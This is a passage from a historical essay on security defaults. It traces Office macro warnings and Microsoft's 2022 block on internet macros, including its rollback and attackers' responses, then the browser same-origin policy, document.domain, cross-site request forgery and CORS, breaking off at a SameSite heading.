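Office 2010 added Protected View, a sandbox in which files from the internet open for reading only. In *Protected View in Office 2010*, Vikas Malhotra wrote that his team at Microsoft had removed an older prompt about whether an attachment came from a trustworthy source. He found that question "extremely hard" to answer without seeing the file. With Protected View, users could read the file first, click Enable Editing to leave the sandbox, and then click Enable Content to run any macros.

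Clicking Enable Content also had a longer-lasting effect than clicking the old buttons. Microsoft's *Security overview for Office 2010* describes how Office saved the choice and ran the same file's macros without a prompt the next time. Microsoft presented this as a way to interrupt people less, but it also meant that after one mistaken click, the file's macros could run again without a warning. The default setting, "Disable all macros with notification", stayed in place until 2022, when the change described in Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* began to reach users.

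### Why macro malware declined and came back

Around the end of 2014, SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft's malware researchers had seen a sharp increase in malicious macros over the previous month. The researchers said such threats had declined after Microsoft made "Disable all macros with notification" the default, but that attackers were now persuading people to enable macros by hand.

The default probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. Office XP and Office 2003 had been stricter, so the decline can't simply be the result of a tighter rule in 2007. Ducklin credited another change, which made it harder for macros to copy themselves into clean files. This helped end self-spreading viruses like Concept, although criminals could still prepare an infected document and send it to each victim. Attackers also had methods that required no macros. Malhotra described how they exploited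 errors in the way Office read its older file formats, and some attackers may have switched to these methods while macros were less rewarding.

By April 2015, macro malware had infected half a million computers, according to Microsoft's figures in The Register's *Macroviruses are BACK and are the future of malware, says Microsoft* (2015). In March 2016, the company reported that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros. That figure covered attacks detected by Office 365's email protection service, many of which presumably failed, and it measured macros' share of attacks on Office, not the number of attacks. Still, attackers evidently found that enough people clicked past the warnings to make macros worth using.

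### What the prompt asked of the user

The warnings all left users to judge whether a macro was safe, with very little evidence. Safari Books Online's *Office 2000 Security* points out that Office could detect macro code in a document but could not tell whether the code was dangerous. An expert could have inspected the code, but an accounts clerk opening an invoice probably could not read Visual Basic.

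Most of Microsoft's advice therefore concerned the sender, but knowing the sender was a poor guide to whether a file was safe. Concept spread through documents that colleagues exchanged in good faith, and Melissa's messages came from acquaintances. A signature could establish who had signed a macro, but not whether the signer's computer was infected. In its 1999 white paper, Microsoft considered a macro signed by a co-worker whose certificate Office could not verify. It wrote that the macro was probably safe to enable if the co-worker was at least as diligent as the user about disabling suspicious macros, but few people know that about their colleagues.

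The message bar and Protected View were meant to let users read the document before deciding whether to click. In an attack, however, the attacker had written the document and could use it to persuade them to click. Ducklin described files that "explained" which button to press, often with an arrow pointing to it and a plausible reason for the request.

Users also had an immediate reason to accept macros. If they refused a legitimate one, the spreadsheet visibly failed to work, whereas accepting a malicious one might have no visible effect for days. Most macros people encountered at work were presumably harmless, so enabling them usually caused no problems. In a 2015 report quoted in CyberCureME's *Now Microsoft Office 2016 can block macro malware attacks*, Microsoft suggested that users had become "so accustomed to clicking the Enable content or similar warning bars" that they felt confident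 weighing the risk themselves. This was the company's interpretation, not a measurement, but it fits the success of the attacks.

### The optional block of 2016

In March 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a policy they could use to block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that Windows had labelled as coming from the internet, without asking users whether to run them. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* describes the policy, which exempted files that staff opened from their own OneDrive storage or their organisation's SharePoint site.

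Microsoft illustrated the policy with an invented employee, James, who receives a malicious Word document by email. The document opens in Protected View, but a message at the top persuades him to leave it. Under the ordinary default, he could then click Enable Content to run the macros. Under the policy, he sees a notice that his administrator has blocked them, with no button to override the block. He becomes suspicious and calls the IT department. Earlier prompts could not have protected James once he believed the attacker, but the policy did.

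But it was off by default, and Microsoft announced it in the same post as the 98% figure. The company had resisted stricter defaults before. Ducklin, who worked for the security firm Sophos, recalled that the security industry had spent years asking for a version of Office in which users could leave out macros or turn them off. He said Microsoft answered with "a resounding 'No'", because reviewers and customers judged software by what it did when they first installed it, and rivals would have portrayed Office as a product without macros. Ducklin called this argument annoying but understandable, and admitted that he had simplified it. CISA later described the same motive for permissive defaults.

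There appears to be no public count of the organisations that turned the policy on. The nearest evidence is in Microsoft's *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection* (2016), which says that customers' most common request was to have the policy in Office 2013 as well, and that Microsoft added it that September. The requests show that some administrators wanted it, but those who write to Microsoft about security policies are unlikely to be typical.

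To use the policy, an organisation needed someone who knew it existed, could work out which files would stop working, and controlled the organisation's computers. A five-person firm without an administrator was unlikely to meet any of these conditions, and home users had nobody to set the policy for them. Some small firms could not have used it even if they had known about it, because Microsoft offers these policies in Microsoft 365 Apps for enterprise but not in Microsoft 365 Apps for business.

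## Office macros since 2022 and the block on internet files

On 7 February 2022, Microsoft announced that users would no longer be able to turn on macros with one click in files from the internet. Administrators had been able to impose a similar block since 2016, so the new default affected only those without such a block, including home users and firms without an administrator. Microsoft said it needed to make macros harder to enable because criminals were sending files to people who "unknowingly enable" the macros in them. The change applied to Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word on Windows, but not to Office on Macs, phones or the web.

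### How Office decides whether to run a macro

The block depends on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to a file to record that it came from the internet. Browser downloads and email attachments usually get one. Windows stores the label with the file under the name Zone.Identifier, and anyone can read it in Notepad. It contains a number for the zone the file came from: 0 for the user's own computer, 1 for the local intranet, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites.

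The zone number in a file's label matters more than the label's presence. A Microsoft employee explained to an administrator that Windows may also label files from trusted sites, but Office does not block macros in those files by default. It blocks macros in files from zone 3.

When a user opens a labelled file that contains macros, Office goes through a series of checks and stops at the first one that settles the matter. Microsoft publishes the order in its guide for administrators:

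1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, Office runs the macros.
2. If the macros have a digital signature and the computer lists the signer as a trusted publisher, Office runs them.
3. If an administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it, whether it allows or blocks them.
4. If the user opened this file before the change and clicked Enable Content, Office runs the macros.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

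These checks establish where the file is, who signed it and what people decided about it earlier, but none of them examines what the macro does.

Because Office checks a file's location first, a policy that blocks macros has no effect on files in a Trusted Location, and anyone who can save a file there can get its macros to run. In versions sold for a single payment, such as Office 2019, the fourth check comes before the third, so a user's earlier click on Enable Content can override the administrator's policy. Exempting previously trusted files kept many existing spreadsheets working, but it also exempted any malicious file that a user had already enabled.

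Suppose a supplier emails a price list with macros to a purchasing clerk. Windows labels the attachment with a 3. The clerk saves it in the Downloads folder, which is not a Trusted Location. The supplier has not signed the macros, the clerk's firm has set no policy, and the clerk has never opened the file before. Office therefore reaches the last step and blocks the macros.

An identical copy of the price list is in a company folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service. The OneDrive program syncs that folder to the clerk's computer but does not label the files it downloads as coming from the internet. When the clerk opens the copy, Office therefore applies the older default and offers an Enable Content button. One click runs the same macros that Office blocked in the attachment.

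If the clerk instead downloaded the copy from the OneDrive website with a browser, the file would normally get a label and Office would block its macros. If the clerk chose "Open in Desktop App" on that website, the file would get no label. Treating company storage more leniently makes sense as long as only trustworthy people can add files to it, but an attacker who had taken over an employee's account could add files too.

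Labelling is less predictable for email between colleagues. One administrator found that an attachment sent directly from a colleague had no label, but got one if the message left the company and came back. Some recipients' computers also labelled internal attachments while others did not. A Microsoft employee replied that attachments from within an organisation normally get no label, and that Outlook might be using additional rules to decide what counted as internal.

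The rule can also block macros in a company's own files. If staff reach a shared drive by its IP address, for instance, Office blocks the macros unless someone has added the drive to the trusted sites or the local intranet zone.

### The button moves to the file's properties

Before the change, Office showed a yellow bar with an Enable Content button. The new bar is red, has the heading "Security Risk" and offers only a Learn More button. The button opens the help page *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked*, where Microsoft asks users whether they were expecting a file with macros and whether a stranger is encouraging them to enable the macros.

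Users can still override the block, but no longer from within the document. They have to find the file in its folder, right-click it, choose Properties, tick the Unblock box and open the file again. Ticking the box removes the Mark of the Web. Administrators can also remove it with the Unblock-File command.

This override applies to a single file, whereas the one in Excel 2003 lowered the security level for every workbook. It is also harder to exploit, because the attacker has to talk the victim through several steps in another window instead of placing an arrow in the document that points at the Enable Content button. Some victims will presumably still follow the instructions. There seems to be no public figure for how many people tick Unblock, or how often the files they unblock are malicious.

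Businesses that distribute macros can sign them, but this requires a certificate, and each customer has to accept the signer as a trusted publisher. Office then runs everything signed with that certificate, and because the setting belongs to Windows, it can affect other programs too. Signing doesn't get around the block for Excel add-ins, which are files that add functions to Excel. For those, the customer has to remove the label or move the file to a Trusted Location.

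### The rollback of July 2022

Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet on 12 April 2022, starting with customers who had signed up for previews. It then extended the block to the Current Channel, the default source of updates for Office subscribers. That step was scheduled for 6 June.

Users soon complained. On 30 June 2022, a user called akountourides, who ran a software business, posted *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!* on Microsoft's forum, saying they were "hugely concerned" about the effect on the business and its clients. Angela Robertson of Microsoft replied the next day that she had passed this on to the team "so the gaps can be well understood".

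On 6 July, Vince Hardwick was preparing a video to show customers the new red bar, but he couldn't get it to appear. His company made a toolkit that relied on macros. BornCity's *Microsoft does not want to block macros in Office by default* (2022) reproduces his account. He made a small workbook that displayed a message, then uploaded it to cloud storage and downloaded it again so that Windows would label it. Office showed the old bar with Enable Content. He got the same result with a copy from SharePoint, an attachment from his personal email address and a workbook by someone else. He wondered whether Microsoft's antivirus program was overruling the block.

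Hardwick asked about it under the original announcement. Robertson answered within nine minutes, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocks without telling customers* (2022). She said that a rollback had started "based on feedback" and apologised that it had begun before Microsoft announced it. Microsoft notified administrators on 7 July and then added a note to the announcement calling the rollback temporary. The rollback may have started as early as 30 June, the date given in a press report quoted by OSnews.

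#### Who objected

Much of the public criticism came from people who sold or supported macros. One commenter, whose whole business was producing Excel reports, heard from clients about the block every day and called the Learn More button "an idiotic option". Another wanted a way to list trusted senders in Outlook so that accountants could keep emailing workbooks with macros.

Hardwick complained about the rollback. According to The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* (2022), his company had been "scrambling" since mid-June to get a certificate and sign its macros. It had just paid for one and got everything working for its customers when Microsoft withdrew the block. He called this "very poor product management". Firms that prepared had spent money because of the block, and Microsoft then removed the reason for that spending for a few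 weeks.

The next commenter welcomed the rollback, arguing that the Mark of the Web was "for advanced teams" and that small and even mid-sized businesses would "implode" if Microsoft went ahead without simplifying it and explaining it better. Large organisations could use a policy to restore the old warning bar while they prepared, but firms on the business edition of Microsoft 365 Apps could not.

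Not every macro developer opposed the block. *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), a post on No Longer Set, a blog for Microsoft Access developers, described the users' response as "collective rage" but said the policy itself was sound because Office files with macros were a significant threat.

The reversal dismayed security researchers. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, wrote that "disappointed" was an understatement. He had estimated in February that about a quarter of ransomware attacks began with macros. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the reversal "a terrible idea" because she had seen so many attackers use macros against civil society groups. Shane Huntley, who led the Google team that tracks government-backed hackers, thought that blocking macros would do "infinitely more" against real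 threats than all the blog posts his field produced. AskWoody (2022), a site for Windows users and administrators, urged Microsoft not to give up. It wanted macros off by default, with administrators able to turn them on where needed.

#### What the feedback might have been

Microsoft gave no reason beyond "feedback", and its employees did not answer users who asked what the feedback was. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, thought the delay was "exactly what many of Microsoft's largest customers need", because the block would affect thousands of processes that businesses depended on. He did not claim to know what those customers had told Microsoft. Creative Collaboration's *Microsoft makes major course reversal, allows Office to run untrusted macros* (2022) reprints the Ars Technica report that quotes him.

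Office Watch suggested that Microsoft had withdrawn the block because of either angry large customers or a serious bug, and thought the bug more likely. It reasoned that large customers could already have switched the block off by policy, so Microsoft didn't need to withdraw it for everyone. Sims (2022), in *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns*, thought many users might have complained because they didn't understand why their macros had stopped working.

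Microsoft's next step fits Sims's suggestion best. On 20 July it announced that it was resuming the rollout, and the only improvements it mentioned were clearer instructions for users and administrators, with files on SharePoint and network drives as examples. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* (2022) compared the old and new versions of the administrators' guide and found about a thousand extra words, most of them in a table of ways to unblock files. The public record therefore suggests that Microsoft brought back the same block with better instructions for unblocking files, though it could also have fixed a bug without mentioning it, and large customers could have complained in private.

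The Current Channel began to receive the block again on 27 July. Two slower channels for businesses followed on 11 October, and the slowest on 10 January 2023. Microsoft added the block to Publisher, its page-layout program, in February 2023 and to Project, its planning software, in August 2024. Office Watch's *October 2026 Office Changes* (2026) gave 1 October 2026 as the day Publisher's subscription version would stop working, less than four years after it received the block.

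### How much of the fall came before the block

Eight days after the resumption announcement, the security firm Proofpoint published figures that seemed to show a very large effect. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reported that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns that used Windows shortcuts or container files (files that hold other files, such as ZIP archives) rose by nearly 175%.

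Proofpoint's figures count campaigns, which are groups of malicious emails that its researchers analysed by hand and judged to belong together. A campaign could contain a few messages or many, and the count includes failed attacks. For part of the decline, Computer Weekly gave the number of campaigns that used VBA macros, which fell from just under 70 in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022.

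But Proofpoint's count ended almost a month before the general rollout on 27 July. Until June, only customers who had opted into previews had the block, and even customers on the Current Channel had it for only a few weeks before the rollback. Computer Weekly attributed the fall to Microsoft making macros harder to enable, but Microsoft had not yet done this for most people when Proofpoint was counting.

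Attackers may have reacted to the announcement instead. Criminals who expected a method to stop working had a reason to test others early, and some of Proofpoint's dates fit this explanation. At least ten of the groups it tracked started using shortcut files after February 2022, and more than half of the 15 groups that used ISO files, a type of container, started after January. But the number of VBA campaigns rose slightly in March and April, just after the announcement, and Proofpoint could not attribute the rise to any single group.

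Microsoft had already begun to disable Excel's older XLM macros (also called Excel 4.0 macros) by default in October 2021, the month in which Proofpoint's comparison starts. The 66% figure covers both XLM and VBA macros, so this earlier change could account for some of the fall. It cannot directly explain why VBA campaigns fell by a similar proportion.

In an article on Proofpoint's website, Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary said there was "probably a confluence of factors". He said attackers had been diversifying for years and the whole industry was paying more attention to macros. Microsoft declined to comment on the figures when The Record asked.

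The block had reached every update channel by mid-January 2023, so data from that year are better evidence of its effect. IBM (2024) counted spam emails with malicious VBA documents and found 93% fewer in 2023 than in 2022, with almost none after late March. IBM credited Microsoft's default. Other defences were also improving, so the block may not account for the whole decline, but IBM saw no revival of macro malware in 2023 like the one around the end of 2014.

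### Files without the label

Many attackers first turned to files that avoided the Mark of the Web. When a victim downloaded an ISO file, which is a copy of a whole disc, Windows labelled the ISO file but not a spreadsheet inside it. Office therefore treated the spreadsheet like the clerk's synchronised copy and showed the old bar with Enable Content. According to Proofpoint, attackers could do the same with ZIP and RAR archives. The security firm Outflank had already published several such methods for professionals who test companies' defences.

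Containers could also deliver attacks that did not involve Office. Some held a Windows shortcut that started a malicious program when the victim opened it. Proofpoint reported a 1,675% rise in campaigns with shortcut files, which suggests they were very rare in October 2021. Matt Wixey of Sophos also saw archives and disk images, including obscure formats such as ARJ and LZH, become more common as detections of ordinary Office files fell.

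Windows can also attach the label only on disks that use its NTFS format, so a file saved to a memory stick with the older FAT32 format has no label. The label is therefore an unreliable record of where a file came from. Office treats an unlabelled file as local, although an earlier program may have failed to pass the label on. A stricter default that blocked all unlabelled macros would also have blocked those in workbooks that accountants write on their own computers.

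Attackers soon moved on from containers. Cybersecurity Dive described a rise from June 2022 in HTML smuggling, in which an attachment contains a web page that assembles a malicious file on the victim's computer. Attackers then turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, whose pages can have other files embedded in them. According to TechSpot, Proofpoint found six OneNote campaigns in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023.

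The OneNote wave was over by the end of March. In April, Microsoft started to block dangerous types of embedded files, which IBM thought was probably why the attacks did not continue. ISO files also became rare, making up 3% of the containers and archives that IBM saw in 2023. IBM thought email filters had adapted, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to email a disk image.

By the end of 2023, more attackers were using links, either in the email itself or in an attached PDF. IBM pointed out that companies cannot block all links and PDFs, because their staff need them. Attackers also went back to an error in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had fixed in November 2017, and it became the most common software flaw in malicious spam in 2023. It let attackers run code without macros, but only on computers without the update.

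Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* attributed this constant experimentation largely to the block. Attackers who had once relied on predictable methods were now changing them rapidly. Other groups might copy a new technique within weeks or months, but no single technique had replaced macros. Frequent changes probably made attacks more expensive, especially for groups without the resources to develop new methods. Neither Proofpoint's campaign counts nor IBM's spam figures show whether fewer people were infected.

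### Excel 4.0 macros, add-ins and ActiveX

Microsoft has changed several related defaults, and most of the changes block an action where Office used to ask the user. In July 2021, Microsoft added a setting to restrict Excel 4.0 macros. Pidgeon (2022) announced in January 2022, in *Excel 4.0 (XLM) macros now restricted by default for customer protection*, that this setting was now on by default. Microsoft had started the rollout with the Current Channel and planned to reach the slowest channel in July 2022.

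Microsoft next restricted XLL add-ins, which extend Excel with compiled code. Attackers had begun to use them a little more after the XLM announcement. In *Block untrusted XLL add-ins by default*, Gedion Alemayehu of Microsoft described a new default for preview users of Version 2302, released in early 2023, that stopped people from enabling an XLL add-in from the internet with one click. Add-ins from Microsoft's store were unaffected.

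Microsoft took longer to change the default for ActiveX, an old technology for putting interactive controls such as buttons and forms into documents, which gives those controls deep access to the computer. Until 2024, Office asked users whether to enable controls that might be dangerous. Microsoft (2024) told administrators that Office 2024 would disable all ActiveX controls from its release that October, and that subscribers would get the same default from April 2025. Existing controls may still appear as pictures, but users can't click them. Microsoft's support page still describes this default.

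In *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365* (2025), Zaeem Patel of Microsoft explained how to turn the controls back on. The user opens the Trust Center, Office's security settings, and selects the old option, which asks before enabling controls. Unlike the Unblock box, this setting affects other files too, so someone who needs one old form is again prompted about every file with ActiveX controls. The only comment under the post, from a customer asking how to find which of their organisation's files used ActiveX, has no reply.

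Microsoft's *New Trust Center settings to block insecure file open protocols* (2025) announced that, from Version 2508, Office would stop opening files through FPRPC, an outdated protocol. Office would switch to a safer method automatically, so most users would have nothing to decide. Those who still needed FPRPC could turn it back on unless an administrator had prevented it.

A change to links between workbooks was more disruptive. According to Microsoft's *External workbook links to blocked file types will be disabled by default* (2025), Excel would have stopped updating links to file types that an organisation had blocked. Existing links would have kept their last values, and new ones would have returned the error #BLOCKED. A user might not notice, and could go on working with last month's prices. The rollout was due to start in November 2025, but on 25 November Microsoft put it on hold,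 this time telling administrators directly.

In April 2024, Microsoft also retired Application Guard, an optional protection that businesses could use to open untrusted documents in an isolated virtual machine. The company planned to remove it from Office in stages from February 2026. Documents that used to open in Application Guard now open in Protected View.

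## The same-origin policy in browsers and its early exceptions

If browsers did not keep pages separate, a script in a hostile page could read the messages in a webmail inbox left open in another window and send them to the page's author, without a click from the user. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter from a security course at Berkeley, uses Gmail as its example of this danger.

The same-origin policy prevents a script in a hostile page from reading the user's inbox, because the two pages have different origins. A browser can check this by comparing their addresses, without asking the user, whereas Office asked users whether they trusted macros they could not judge.

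### Which addresses match

An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. The scheme is the http or https at the start, the host is the name of the server, and the port is a number that identifies one service on that server. Most addresses leave out the port, in which case the browser assumes 80 for http and 443 for https.

Ruderman, in *The Same Origin Policy*, a page for developers on Mozilla's site, compared five addresses with `http://store.company.com/dir/page.html`:

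| Second address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `http://store.company.com/dir2/other.html` | Yes | Only the folder and file name differ |
| `http://store.company.com/dir/inner/another.html` | Yes | Only the folder and file name differ |
| `https://store.company.com/secure.html` | No | Different scheme |
| `http://store.company.com:81/dir/etc.html` | No | Port 81 instead of 80 |
| `http://news.company.com/dir/other.html` | No | Different host |

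The comparison does not depend on who owns a page. Two students with pages in different folders on one university server share an origin, even if they don't trust each other. The company runs both its shop and news pages, but they have different origins.

Browsers also differed in the details. Netscape's guide for programmers, *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x*, treats an address that includes ":80" as different from the same address without it, whereas CS 161 treats them as the same. *Browser Security Handbook, part 2* (Zalewski, 2008) reports that Internet Explorer ignored the port when one page tried to read another.

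### Netscape, 1995 and 1996

Brendan Eich wrote the JavaScript prototype at Netscape in ten days in May 1995, largely on his own, and created the same-origin policy there soon after. The policy was meant to protect a user's session with one website from interference by other, untrusted sites. In the summary of a talk, *The Same-Origin Saga* (2012), Eich wrote that he created it "under duress for Netscape 2, 3, and 4".

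He did not explain the duress in that summary, but the security problems of early 1996 are a likely cause. David Flanagan described several of them in *Security Holes and Security Hobbles*, a section of JavaScript: The Definitive Guide. In Navigator 2.0, a script could open about:cache, a built-in page that listed files the browser had stored, in a window too small to notice. It could read the links there, which revealed which sites the user had visited, and submit them to a server in a hidden form. A script could explore the folders on the user's disk in much the same way. Another attack submitted an empty form to an email address as soon as a page loaded, which gave the page's author every visitor's email address. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, warned in a news brief that a script could also disguise a file upload as a harmless button to obtain a password file.

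Netscape first patched these holes one at a time. On 13 March 1996, Netscape's Jeff Weinstein told a security mailing list that a version in which users could disable JavaScript had gone up "a few hours ago" (Weinstein (1996), in *Re: Netscape && FTP sites*). This was Navigator 2.01. TidBITS's *Netscape Posts Two Updates* noted that with JavaScript off, sites that relied on it heavily, including Netscape's own, might not load properly, even though they might load in browsers that had never supported JavaScript. The setting was as crude as Word's because users could only turn off all scripts or none.

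People found more holes almost as soon as 2.01 came out. According to Flanagan, these holes and the bad press led Netscape to release version 2.02, which stopped scripts from reading anything in a window or frame whose contents came from a different server. This rule blocked the attacks on about:cache and the disk, as well as others that nobody had thought of yet. It also kept a page on the internet from reading a company's private intranet through an employee's browser. Netscape had been listing what scripts must not read, and now refused all reading across servers by default, much as Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended in 1975.

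Flanagan wrote that the general rule seemed to work well, and that a long time passed before anyone found a new hole. That hole was in Netscape's attempt to stop pages from automatically submitting forms by email. Its check missed some kinds of form, so a page could still collect visitors' email addresses.

#### 2.0 or 2.02?

Sources disagree about when the policy began. *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x* dates it to Navigator 2.0, "with necessary coverage fixes" in 2.01 and 2.02, and Ruderman also gives 2.0. Flanagan presents the general rule as new in 2.02. Both are probably right, if version 2.0 had partial checks that 2.02 extended to whole windows and documents, but Netscape's guide does not say what 2.0 already blocked.

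The general rule is easier to date. The README file for Navigator 2.02 (Netscape, 1996) has a file date of 29 April 1996 and mentions "new security and privacy enhancements". Accounts that place 2.02 in 1995 are therefore wrong, although Netscape released the first test versions of 2.0 that year.

Even on the later date, Netscape's general rule arrived about seven months after the first test version of a browser with JavaScript, whereas Microsoft took almost 27 years after the Concept virus to start blocking macros from the internet by default. Few sites can have depended on reading one another's pages by April 1996, so Netscape risked breaking much less than Microsoft did. However, Internet Explorer 3.0 lacked the rule, and Flanagan warned that a script could therefore find out which programs were in a user's Windows start menu.

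### The developers who lost something

Flanagan accepted the need for restrictions but called this one "draconian". In *The Data-Tainting Security Model*, another section of JavaScript: The Definitive Guide, he complained that he could not put a debugging tool on his website for other developers to use on their scripts. They would have to download and install it on their own sites first. The restriction also prevented anyone from writing a script that followed links across the web. His more basic objection was that a script does no harm by reading private data if it never sends the data anywhere.

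Netscape was testing a system based on that idea, called data tainting, in Navigator 3.0. It let scripts read data from other servers but labelled each value with the server it came from. The label stayed with anything derived from the value, such as part of a password. If a script tested the value and acted on the result, the script also acquired the label. When a script tried to send labelled data to a server that did not own it, the browser asked the user whether to allow it.

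Data tainting was off by default, and users could turn it on only by setting an environment variable before starting the browser. Flanagan warned that those who did would "spend a lot of time responding to dialogs". He expected tainting to become the default in version 4.0, once Netscape had found a way to ask fewer questions. Instead, Netscape removed it from that version, according to its guide *JavaScript Security*.

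Its replacement also relied on prompts. An author could digitally sign a script, which could then ask the user for extra privileges. A later edition of the guide, Oracle's *JavaScript Security*, lists one privilege that let a script pass the origin check for any document and another that let it read any file on the user's disks. This override resembled Office's signed macros. Unsigned scripts raised no prompts and stayed under the same-origin policy.

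### Other sites' scripts and images

The policy mainly limits reading. *Same Origin Policy*, by the web's main standards body, W3C, says that one origin may generally send information to another but may not receive information from it. A page can link to another site, submit a form to it, or display its images. W3C points out that a ban on sending would also ban links between sites, leaving no web at all.

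A page can also include a script from another site, and that script runs with the page's rights. In CS 161's example, cs161.org includes a tracking script from google.com. The script has the origin of cs161.org, so it can read the rest of the page, including what a visitor types. This exception lets thousands of sites share one copy of a library or use the same advertising service. But each site has to trust the supplier completely, and an attacker who alters the supplier's file gains access to every page that includes it.

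The exceptions for images and frames are much narrower than the one for scripts. A page can learn the dimensions of an image from another site but cannot read its contents, and a framed page keeps the origin of its own address. But a script runs with the origin of the page that includes it, whatever address the code came from. Eich was still trying to change this in 2012, when he proposed giving scripts from other sites their own origin, related to the page's but distinguishable from it.

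The exception can also leak data. If a site's private data is valid JavaScript, another page can load it as a script and may learn its contents. W3C therefore warns sites not to rely on the same-origin policy to keep data in such formats secret.

### document.domain

Large companies soon found the rule too strict for their own sites. A script on home.netscape.com might need to read a page on developer.netscape.com, but the rule blocked it because the hosts differ. Navigator 3.0 therefore let pages change a property called document.domain, as Flanagan explained in *The domain Property*, from JavaScript: The Definitive Guide. If a page on each server set it to "netscape.com", the two could read each other. A page could only shorten its own host name, so pages on other domains could not set the property to "netscape.com".

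However, the two pages could not stop other pages under the same domain from gaining the same access. Suppose a company's login and account pages both set document.domain to "company.com". A page on its neglected discussion forum, at forum.company.com, can set the same value and then read both of them. An attacker who finds a way to run a script on the forum can therefore reach the account pages too. Zalewski called the mechanism a "security tarpit" and concluded that in many situations sites could not use it safely.

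Later features, such as postMessage, gave sites safer ways to cooperate. With postMessage, a page can send a message to a page from another origin without letting it read anything else. In 2022, when the document.domain exception was about 26 years old, Google announced that Chrome would stop letting pages change document.domain by default. Removing the exception meant warning the sites that depended on it. A site that still needs the old behaviour can ask for it in a header, the part of a web response that carries instructions for the browser.

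### Files on the user's disk

Addresses that begin with file: refer to files on the user's disk and usually contain no host. The early rule did not say how to compare them, and some browsers treated all local files as one origin. This suited people who kept a manual or a small application as a folder of linked pages. But if a user saved a hostile page and opened it from disk, its script could read unrelated files, such as a tax return. Zalewski thought users were generally unaware of the risk.

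In Zalewski's tests in 2008 and 2009, Internet Explorer 6 to 8, Firefox 2 and Opera let a local page read unrelated local files, while Firefox 3, Safari and Chrome did not. Firefox 3 based its rule on folders. Zalewski found this sensible, although it might break some unusual local applications and might not protect files in a shared downloads folder, where a hostile page would probably be.

Netscape Communicator 4.0 stopped web pages from loading scripts from the user's disk. Users could restore the old behaviour with a line in their preferences file, but Netscape warned that this "opens a security hole".

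### Cookies and forged requests

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website gives to a browser, which sends it back with later requests to that site. After a user logs in, the cookie usually serves as proof of identity. Browsers traditionally attached it to every request to the site, including requests caused by another site's page. This lets a user follow a link from a friend's blog to a shop and still be logged in.

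It also makes cross-site request forgery possible. Suppose the webmail site has a settings form with a box for a forwarding address. The hostile page contains a hidden copy of that form, with the attacker's address filled in. When the page loads, its script submits the form to the webmail site. The browser attaches the user's cookie because the request is going to that site. The webmail server receives a valid cookie and a properly completed form, so it saves the new address.

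The server then sends back a confirmation. The same-origin policy stops the hostile page from reading the confirmation or the inbox, but the attacker still receives a copy of every new message because of a single forged request.

Braun (2012), in *Origin Policy Enforcement in Modern Browsers*, called this behaviour "ambient authentication", meaning that a request carries the user's credentials whichever page caused it. Some attacks don't need a form, because a page can include an "image" whose address is a command to the other site, such as one to delete a message. Zalewski found that sites seldom followed the web's rule that fetching an address should not change anything on the server.

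Sites can defend against this by putting a random secret in each form and rejecting any submission without it. This defence depends on the same-origin policy, which lets the hostile page send a form but stops it from reading the secret in the webmail site's page. Zalewski described another defence, in which a site accepts only requests with a special header that scripts can add when writing to their own origin. For years, each site had to add such a check itself, so sites whose developers did not know about the problem had no protection. Browsers later began providing part of this protection through the SameSite cookie default, which withholds many cookies from requests that other sites cause.

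### CORS, or permission from the site that owns the data

The ban on reading also blocked useful exchanges. For example, a travel site's page could not directly read a forecast from a weather service, even if the service allowed it. The travel site could fetch the forecast through its own server, which was slower, or include it as a script, which gave the weather service full access to the page.

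Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets the weather service give permission instead. When a script on the travel site asks for the forecast, the browser adds a header that names the page's origin:

```
GET /forecast?city=Oslo HTTP/1.1
Host: api.weather.example
Origin: https://travel.example
```

The weather service replies with the forecast and a header of its own:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://travel.example
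Content-Type: application/json
```

The browser checks that the two origins match and then lets the script read the forecast. Without the second header, the forecast would still reach the browser, but the script could not read it. The service could instead reply with an asterisk, which allows any origin. To share responses to requests that carry cookies, the service has to name the origin and send another header that allows this.

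Some requests, such as one to delete a record, could do damage before the browser receives a reply. For these, the browser first sends a separate "preflight" request to check whether the site would accept the real one. It skips this step for requests that an ordinary form could already send, so CORS does not stop the forged change to the forwarding address.

Browser makers took some time to agree on cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). Zalewski reported that Mozilla had dropped an early version from Firefox 3, partly because it would have exposed some badly built sites to new attacks. Microsoft had a rival scheme that never sent cookies, which he considered safer but less useful. He called the dispute a feud and could not tell which side would win. Firefox 3.5 and Safari 4 then adopted CORS, and Internet Explorer followed in version 10.

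Unlike the usual override, CORS leaves the decision to the site that holds the data. In Office, the user granted access by clicking Enable Content, at the request of a document that an attacker might have written. A hostile page can also request data under CORS, but an attacker's own site can grant access only to its own contents. Because users see no prompt, they cannot be tricked into accepting one, but they also cannot see when a site grants access by mistake. If a careless developer programs the webmail server to approve whatever origin appears in the request, and to allow cookies, the hostile page in the other window may be able to read the inbox.

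## Later attempts to tighten browser cookie and network defaults

Netscape could stop pages from reading one another in 1996 because few sites relied on that access yet. By 2019, banks, advertisers and printer manufacturers had built products that relied on browsers' default permissions. Google, which makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, tried to withdraw three of these permissions. It succeeded with the cookies that enabled many forged requests, but gave up on the cookies used for much online advertising. It needed two designs and about five years to restrict websites' access to devices in people's homes.

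### SameSite=Lax

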